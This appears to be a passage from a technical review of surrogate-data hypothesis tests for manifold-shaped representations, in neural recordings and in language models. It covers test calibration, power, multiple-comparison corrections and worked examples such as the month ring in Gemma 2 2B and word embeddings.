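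The number of points can also affect these statistics. *How much of persistent homology is topology?* (2026) separates this effect from that of the points' arrangement in models of magnetism by placing the same number of points at random on the same grid. Any statistic with the same value for the real and random placements depends only on density. For neural data, the equivalent precaution is to give every surrogate as many points as the data.

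### Checking the surrogates

Before looking at the test result, a researcher should check that the surrogates match the data on the statistics they are meant to preserve. For smoothness and covariance, this means comparing the autocovariance at each lag and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix across units, both computed after all preprocessing.

Surrogates also have to be random in every other respect. Bodnia and colleagues made theirs by repeatedly finding two units that fired at different times and swapping those times. The loop statistic settled after about two attempted swaps per spike, and they used ten. A fixed 100,000 attempts was too few for two of their recordings. If the swapping stops too early, the surrogates keep some of the data's structure and the test loses power.

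#### Fewer samples than units

The most serious matching problem arises when a researcher estimates the covariance from fewer samples than there are units. Suppose 1,000 units vary independently with equal variance, and the researcher has 100 samples. The true covariance has a participation ratio of 1,000, but the sample covariance has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues and a participation ratio of about

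1 / (1/1,000 + 1/100) = 91.

Drawing 100 new samples from a Gaussian with this estimated covariance adds sampling error a second time. The surrogates' participation ratio is then about 1/(1/91 + 1/100), or 48, so in a test, pure noise would appear to have almost twice as many dimensions as its surrogates.

One remedy is to estimate the covariance from more samples. Another is shrinkage, which moves the estimate towards a simpler matrix, such as one with equal variances and no correlations. The measured participation ratios of the surrogates and the data should then agree. Exact matching also removes the discrepancy but, as explained earlier, can't test the participation ratio.

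Shuffling doesn't remove sampling error. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026) reports that correlations remained after the researchers shuffled each neuron's activity separately, because the recordings were finite. They therefore added a second control, in which they set all covariances between neurons to zero and calculated the result directly.

*Graph-Based Representation Learning of Neuronal Dynamics and Behavior* (2024) uses shuffling to find which correlations exceed this error. It compares each pair of channels with 1,000 shuffles and keeps correlations outside the central 95% of the shuffled values. The test needs a further correction for the number of pairs, because 100 channels give 4,950 pairs, and about 250 would pass by chance even if all the channels were independent. Smooth signals would produce more, because shuffling the time points removes their autocorrelation.

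### Calibration and power

To check a test's size, the researcher generates datasets that satisfy the null hypothesis, treats each one as real data, and runs the whole procedure on it, including any fitting of a covariance or kernel. A test at the 5% level should reject about 10 of 200 such datasets. Sampling error could explain anything from 4 to 16 rejections, but 40 would mean the test is broken.

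To check power, the researcher plants a known manifold. For the ring-or-disc test, this means adding a ring to a surrogate and varying its share f of the variance in the plane. The expected drop in T is f² and the standard deviation is 2/√N, so a drop of 2.5 standard deviations requires

N = 25 / f⁴

independent points. A ring with half the variance needs 400 points, as in the example. A ring with a quarter of the variance needs 6,400. Halving the ring's share multiplies the required number of points by 16.

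T varies less among noisy rings than among Gaussian clouds. For 400 points with f at one half, its spread among rings is about 0.065, so a one-sided 5% test detects such rings more than 90% of the time. With an effective sample size of 40, the test detects them only about 30% of the time.

When a statistic has no formula for its power, researchers have to estimate the power by simulation. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* simulates populations that include grid cells, which are neurons that fire at points on a triangular lattice of locations. It then tests when persistent cohomology, a relative of persistent homology, recovers the known shape. Simulation also lets researchers vary the number and mix of neurons beyond what experiments can currently record.

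A large recording can serve a similar purpose. Bodnia and colleagues drew random subsets of units from MO7 and tested each against its own surrogates. Loops were significant at every subset size, from 25 units up. Enclosed cavities, like the space inside a hollow sphere, were significant in none of the ten subsets of 25 units, seven of the ten subsets of 50, and every subset of 100 or 150. So finding no significant cavities in a recording of 25 units is weak evidence that the tissue lacks them.

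### Many features and many layers

A researcher who tests 100 features in each of 32 layers of a network runs 3,200 tests. At the 5% level, about 160 will reject the null hypothesis even if it is true in every test.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here requires P-values as small as 0.05/3,200. Since the smallest possible P-value is 1/(1 + m), each test needs at least 63,999 surrogates. Using b/m with fewer surrogates can produce false positives, because it can give a P-value of zero, which passes any correction. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 P-values would be exactly zero even if no gene had an effect.

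Combining the tests takes less computation. The researcher generates surrogates for all layers and features together, puts the statistics on a common scale, and records the most extreme value in each surrogate. A feature is significant if its statistic exceeds 95% of these extremes. This method needs no more surrogates than a single test, and it accounts for the strong similarity between neighbouring layers as long as the surrogates preserve it.

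Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejections. For the 18 organoid recordings, a Bonferroni correction would have left none significant, because the smallest possible P-value with 100 surrogates is 1/101. But 13 recordings tied at this minimum, so controlling the false discovery rate gives each of them a corrected value of (18/13)/101, or 0.014.

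### Interpreting the outcome

Rejection rules out the null hypothesis as a good explanation of the statistic, but many shapes may still explain it. In the ring-or-disc test, points spread evenly over a filled disc have T = 4/3 and would be rejected more strongly than the noisy ring, although a disc has no hole. The noisy ring has no hole either, because its noise variance of 0.5 per axis is exactly the value, derived earlier, at which the dip in density at the centre disappears. To claim an empty centre, the researcher would need a further test against surrogates that fill a disc evenly, with the density near the centre as the statistic.

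A simple null hypothesis is easy to reject for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* points out that simple nulls yield more significant spike patterns with less effort, but that a firing rate that changes with the stimulus may cause them. Schreiber and Schmitz give the example of hormone concentrations, which can't be negative. We already know that a Gaussian process is the wrong model for such data, so rejecting it adds no information. The same applies to firing rates, which can't be negative either.

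Failure to reject is harder to interpret. Schreiber and Schmitz tested 1,560 monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate measure, against 99 surrogates and found no sign of nonlinearity. They listed three explanations: the statistic may be insensitive to the nonlinearity, the process may be linear, or the process may be nonlinear but too complex for a single series to show this. They considered the last most likely because of what is known about the equations of climate.

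A failure to reject is more informative when the test's power has been measured. Suppose the test has a size of 5% and would detect the claimed ring 90% of the time. A failure to reject is then 9.5 times as likely under the null hypothesis as under the claim (0.95/0.10), which is substantial evidence against a ring of that strength. If the power is 30%, the ratio is only about 1.4 (0.95/0.70), and the result is very weak evidence against the ring.

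## Applying the tests to curved features in language models

Months and weekdays form rings in language models, while historical years and character counts form open curves. The plots usually show one vector per label, so the claims concern condition means or something close to them. Karkada and colleagues took their month vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using the single prompt "The month of the year is" followed by the month. They did the same for the years from 1700 to 2020. Gaussian-process surrogates need an estimate of the noise in each vector, and a single prompt can't provide one. The weekday ring that Gupta and colleagues examined was better in this respect because it passed through averages over many template sentences.

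Karkada and colleagues also cite work by Wes Gurnee and others on a model that uses a curved representation of a count to decide where to break a line of text. A count has two ends, as a range of years does, so smoothness alone predicts an arch. Researchers have also noticed that such curves ripple, bending back and forth through further dimensions. Smoothness predicts the ripples too, because the higher principal components of a smooth stationary process are faster waves. A test of the count curve or the year curve would therefore need a statistic other than the arch or the ripples.

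### A circle from word counts

Karkada and colleagues developed their theory for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur in the same stretch of text, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their overall frequencies. The embeddings depend on the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

An entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often. Training finds vectors whose inner products approximate this matrix, so the Gram matrix of the month vectors is close to the 12 by 12 block for the months.

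The researchers counted word pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. In the resulting matrix, the entry for two months depended almost entirely on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, and it fell exponentially with that distance. The block of entries for the months is therefore circulant, so the months lie on a circle in calendar order, as in the earlier calculation for twelve points on a ring. The wave with two cycles per year adds a third dimension and bends the circle into a saddle.

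An exponential kernel also limits how flat the ring can be. If similarity falls by a factor ρ per month, with contributions from both directions around the year, the eigenvalue of the wave with k cycles is proportional to

1 / (1 − 2ρ cos(2πk/12) + ρ²).

For ρ = 0.8, the first plane holds 59% of the centred variance, and this share rises only to 63% as ρ approaches 1. A language model's month ring with 90% of its variance in one plane would be flatter than this kernel allows.

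Years also have an exponential kernel, but their scale does not wrap around, so they form the horseshoe that Diaconis and colleagues found for the same kernel.

Real years depart from this curve in two ways. The word embeddings have kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. In Gemma 2 2B, years that share their last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar vectors, because the model reads a year one digit at a time. A test against smooth stationary surrogates could reject the null hypothesis for either reason, although only the first reflects what people write about history.

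#### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle remains even without any information about which months occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence matrix entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their Gram matrix closely matched the original entries. The researchers edited the counts behind word embeddings and did not retrain a language model on text without sentences that mention months together.

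The missing information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Suppose the frequency of each seasonal word rises and falls around its own time of year. Then the co-occurrence of any two such words depends only on how far apart their peaks are, and the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words.

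The edit is small by comparison. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, it changes 144 of M's 625 million entries. No entry of M can exceed 2 in size, so the edit can shift an eigenvalue by at most 12 × 2 = 24, however many seasonal words there are.

The circle depends on the limited number of dimensions. In the simplest form of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings keep only the strongest patterns in the vocabulary, including the time of year.

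Karkada and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a tiny vocabulary. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This control shows that the method does not produce an ordered ring from every set of words.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to shapes other than rings. It replaces the calendar shift with any group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If co-occurrence stays the same when a transformation moves both words, the group determines the possible coordinates of the embeddings. For shifts around the calendar, these coordinates are the Fourier waves, and the text determines only how large each wave is.

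The test on months used a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Replacing each entry of M with the average of all entries with the same separation explained 87% of the variation. Fitting six averages to 66 unrelated numbers would explain about 8%. The predicted positions in the first four principal components had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the month labels. The test counted only the 16% of uses of "may" that looked like the month. Without this filter, the similarity was 0.90.

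Neither figure tests whether the months form a closed loop. On an open scale, two different months can be one to eleven steps apart. A kernel with a free value for each separation would fit at least as well as a circular kernel, which treats eleven steps the same as one. The informative comparison is how much worse the fit becomes when the kernel has to be circular.

Storan and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind for music. They counted the chords in 371 Bach chorales and analysed the 24 major and minor triads. Assuming that only the interval between chords matters leaves 26 free values in M and explains 83.0% of its variation. Adding a symmetry that exchanges major and minor chords leaves 19 free values and still explains 82.2%, which is good evidence for the symmetry. The resulting embeddings contain the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related.

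Their third example directly concerns language models, which earlier work had found to place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. The theory predicts this sphere and its overtones, which are patterns that vary faster across the sky and correspond to the two-cycle wave of the months. Five of seven models had these patterns in the predicted order. In Mistral Large 2, the best-fitting sphere had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions, compared with 0.12 after shuffling the objects. The angle between two objects explained only about half the variation in their similarity, so the sphere is far from a complete description.

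The same study comes close to using a fitted-kernel surrogate. Four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 words, gave a much poorer sphere, with a similarity of 0.55. The researchers fitted a kernel to the books, treated it as the true kernel, and simulated new word counts from it. The simulated books gave spheres of similar quality, so the small sample is enough to explain the poor fit. Researchers could also use this method to test a strong result.

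### Whether the text explains the circle away

Surrogates drawn from the text's own kernel already contain the month ring, so a test against them should not reject the null hypothesis. The ring is still not an artefact of smoothness. Months and years come from the same corpus and algorithm, with kernels of the same form, but only the months form a closed loop. The loop closes because December is about as strongly associated with January in the text as it is with November.

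The theory explains where the circle of months comes from. Word embeddings contain this circle even though their training never requires calendar arithmetic, such as adding five months to November. Finding the circle in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it for such arithmetic, although this inference is common. The deleted-entries experiment also suggests that the circle may encode the season as much as the position in the calendar, since words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to produce it.

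Pairwise counts do not explain everything about the vectors in a language model. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the month names, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When they used the longer prompt, which makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the evidence that they extend to language models is the close match between the shapes.

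### Controls for clouds of activations

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) studies individual activations instead of condition means. Each prompt describes three people who did something on different dates and ends with a question, such as who did it first. Each activation has a label, such as the date of the correct answer.

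Their method takes a hypothesised shape and computes the distance it implies between each pair of labels. For dates arranged on a circle representing the year, this is the straight-line distance between two dates. Multidimensional scaling turns the distances into ideal positions, and a linear regression maps the activations onto these positions. The researchers then measure the error in the distances between held-out activations. They report the negative logarithm of this error, so a higher score is better.

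In the bootstrap comparison, the circle had the best score for dates in all four instruction-tuned models, but its lead was small. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27 and a semicircle, which puts the two ends of the year far apart, scored 2.15. If the scores use natural logarithms, the circle's error was 11% lower than the semicircle's.

The scores are this close partly because of the linear map. A perfect ring contains one cycle of a cosine and one of a sine, and a weighted sum of these reproduces 76% of the variance of a semicircle. A linear map can also turn an open curve into a circle. The sine and cosine of the date are smooth functions of the date, so a linear map can approximate both from a smooth random curve that bends through enough dimensions. A good score for the circle therefore does not show that the two ends of the year meet in the full activation space. Comparing the circle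 and semicircle scores gives better evidence of closure, because an open curve of this kind should fit both shapes well.

Tiblias and colleagues also shuffled the labels as a control for prompts about how long an activity lasts. Each label combined the duration with the starting day, and the hypothesized shape was a flat surface with these two quantities as its coordinates. Shuffling lowered the scores from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5. This drop shows that the activations vary with the labels in an orderly way, but not whether they fit the flat surface better than equally smooth random functions would. A researcher could test this by drawing random functions of both quantities from a Gaussian process, adding noise like that in the data, and running the whole procedure on the result.

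The shape also depends on the question and the word at which the researcher records the activity. When the prompt asked who did something in a particular season, activity recorded at the end of the prompt showed the same dates in clusters instead of a circle. For a question about warm and cold months, the method could not identify a shape because there were only two labels and six of the seven hypotheses had identical scores.

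### Controls for the order of words

Another kind of control concerns how activations change along a text. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features, assume that the statistics of those features stay the same from one position in the text to the next. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by comparing activations from two language models with a stationary surrogate.

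The intrinsic dimension of the activations rose steadily along the text, while that of the surrogate hardly changed. The autocorrelation of the real activations also depended on position in the text, unlike that of the surrogate. The activations at the previous 500 positions accounted for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Lubana and colleagues plot this share with a baseline, which is necessary because even 500 random vectors would account for 22% of the variance of an unrelated vector in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

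These results are evidence against stationarity but do not test for a particular curve. They still suggest caution in using phase-randomised surrogates for such a test, which could reject the null hypothesis merely because activity gains dimensions as the text goes on.

Another control rearranges the words of the text. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (Montemurro and Degli Esposti, 2026) describes the method. It replaces each word with its frequency rank, generates fractional Gaussian noise, a random series whose correlations fade very slowly, and rearranges the words so that their ranks follow the noise. It tunes the noise until the ranks have the same long-range scaling as in the original text.

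Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, applied this surrogate to the word embeddings of 28 literary and scientific texts. They computed the first 20 principal components of each text and marked the words in the top 5% along each one. Their statistic was the standard deviation of the gaps between marked words, divided by the mean gap. It is about 0.975 for words scattered at random and higher for words that come in bursts. The real texts had higher values than both the surrogates and ordinary word shuffles in all 560 combinations of text and component.

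Each surrogate contains the same words as the original, so it has exactly the same embedding covariance. But like any shuffle of rows, it can't be used to test a claim about the shape of the cloud.

The surrogates matched the long-range order of the frequency ranks but not the autocorrelation along the semantic components, which disappeared just as it did after shuffling. The test therefore shows that slow variation in word frequency does not explain the bursts. To find out whether the bursts exceed what a slowly drifting topic would produce, a researcher would need surrogates with the same autocorrelation along the components.

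### The month circle from claim to verdict

A researcher who wants to test whether the months form a ring in one layer of a language model needs to first choose a claim that a test could reject. "The months form a ring" combines claims about calendar order, closure, flatness and roundness. Closure is the best one to test, because smoothness explains the order and the text's kernel predicts how flat the ring should be.

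The data are the mean activations for each month, averaged over a few hundred varied sentences per month, counting "may" only where it is a month. The sentences should not mention the weather or holidays before the month, because those words could produce the ring. The researcher either chooses the layer in advance or takes the most extreme result over all layers and does the same for each surrogate.

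The null hypothesis is that each unit varies randomly but smoothly along an open scale from January to December. The researcher has to choose a kernel, and the choice affects the result. The closure ratio is the squared distance between December and January divided by that between neighbouring months. With the squared-exponential kernel fitted earlier, its expected value is about 13. Karkada and colleagues found that the kernel in the text is exponential, which is rougher and makes the test harder.

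An exponential kernel is easy to fit. If similarity falls by a factor q per month on an open scale, squared distance is proportional to 1 − q for adjacent months and 1 − q² for months two steps apart. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 + q, which gives q. Centring does not affect this ratio, and computing it requires no information about whether December is close to January.

Suppose the real months follow the wrapped exponential kernel with ρ = 0.8. After the researcher subtracts the noise, the ratio is 1.76, so q = 0.76. The statistic is the closure ratio, and its expected value in the surrogates is

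(1 − 0.76¹¹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 4,

compared with 1 in the real ring.

Whether this difference is significant depends on the effective number of independent units. If the neighbouring distances stay at their expected value, the chance that a surrogate's December and January are as close as neighbours is 22% with two independent units, 6% with five and 1% with ten. Even a model with thousands of units can have few effective independent units, because a few strong directions may dominate their covariance. The researcher should therefore estimate the unit covariance from individual activations and check its participation ratio before running the test.

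The test should reject the null hypothesis, because the Gram matrix that Karkada and colleagues obtained from Gemma 2 2B is close to circulant, so December and January should be about as close as any other pair of adjacent months. If the test rejects with the squared-exponential kernel but not with the exponential one, the evidence for closure depends on an assumption about smoothness that the text does not support.

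A second test checks whether the model's ring differs from the one in the text. Its null hypothesis is the wrapped kernel from the co-occurrence counts, and its statistic is the share of variance in the first plane. The surrogates should match the unit covariance only in expectation, because an exact match would fix this share. If the model only reproduces the text's statistics, the test should not reject the null. A larger share in the model than in the surrogates would mean that the model has strengthened the yearly wave relative to its overtones, which might be a sign that it uses the ring.

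The table gives the likely result of each test if the months form a nearly perfect ring. The last column gives the reasons some results provide little evidence for or against the claim.

| Null | Statistic | Expected verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled month labels | Average distance between calendar neighbours | Reject | The surrogates are not smooth |
| Phase randomisation with shared phases | Any measure of shape | Do not reject | A stationary ring has the same shape as its surrogates |
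| Tensor maximum entropy | Closure ratio | Do not reject | The surrogates are already closed loops |
| Gaussian process on an open scale | Closure ratio | Reject, given about ten independent units | December and January are closer than smoothness implies |
| Gaussian process with the text's wrapped kernel | Share of variance in the first plane | Do not reject | The text already predicts the ring |

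### Changing the activity inside the model

Every surrogate test compares one set of activations with another, so it can't show whether the model uses the shape. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing what happens to the output.

Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B's activity at the date, in the model's first layer. They confined the noise to the subspace their method had identified, and accuracy fell as the noise increased. Two dimensions were enough to produce this effect. Noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

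The experiment shows that these few directions carry information the model needs to answer the question, but the random control is weak. Llama-3.2-3B's activations have about 3,000 dimensions, so a random 100-dimensional subspace captures only about 3% of any particular direction. Adding noise to almost any subspace the model uses would do more damage. A stricter control would add equally strong noise to a subspace that encodes something else in the prompt, such as what the people did.

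Adding noise also can't show that the circular shape matters. If the model stored the dates along a line or in twelve separate clusters, noise in the right subspace would make them hard to tell apart in the same way. To test the shape, a researcher has to move the activity to chosen points and predict the model's answer at each.

Gupta and colleagues did this for the weekdays, as described in the first section, and the output behaved more like seven separate states than a continuous variable. No test on the seven condition means could have revealed this, because the means contain no information about the arcs between them. The result is compatible with the report by Engels and colleagues that models calculate with these circles, if the model uses only seven positions on the ring.

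A clear shape can also exist in a model that fails at the task, so the shape's quality is a poor guide to whether the model can use it. Of the four instruction-tuned models in the bootstrap comparison, Qwen2.5-3B had the best circle score for dates, but only the Llama models answered the questions better than chance. Across tasks, Tiblias and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between shape quality and accuracy when they included only models that performed above chance, but the correlation was −0.03 across the three models in their main analysis.

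Editing the training text could also show what causes the ring. In the closest existing experiment, Karkada and colleagues edited the co-occurrence counts. A full version would train one language model on text with no sentence that names more than one month, and another on text that also lacks the seasonal words. If their account of word embeddings also holds for language models, the first model should still have a month ring, and the second should have a much weaker one or none.
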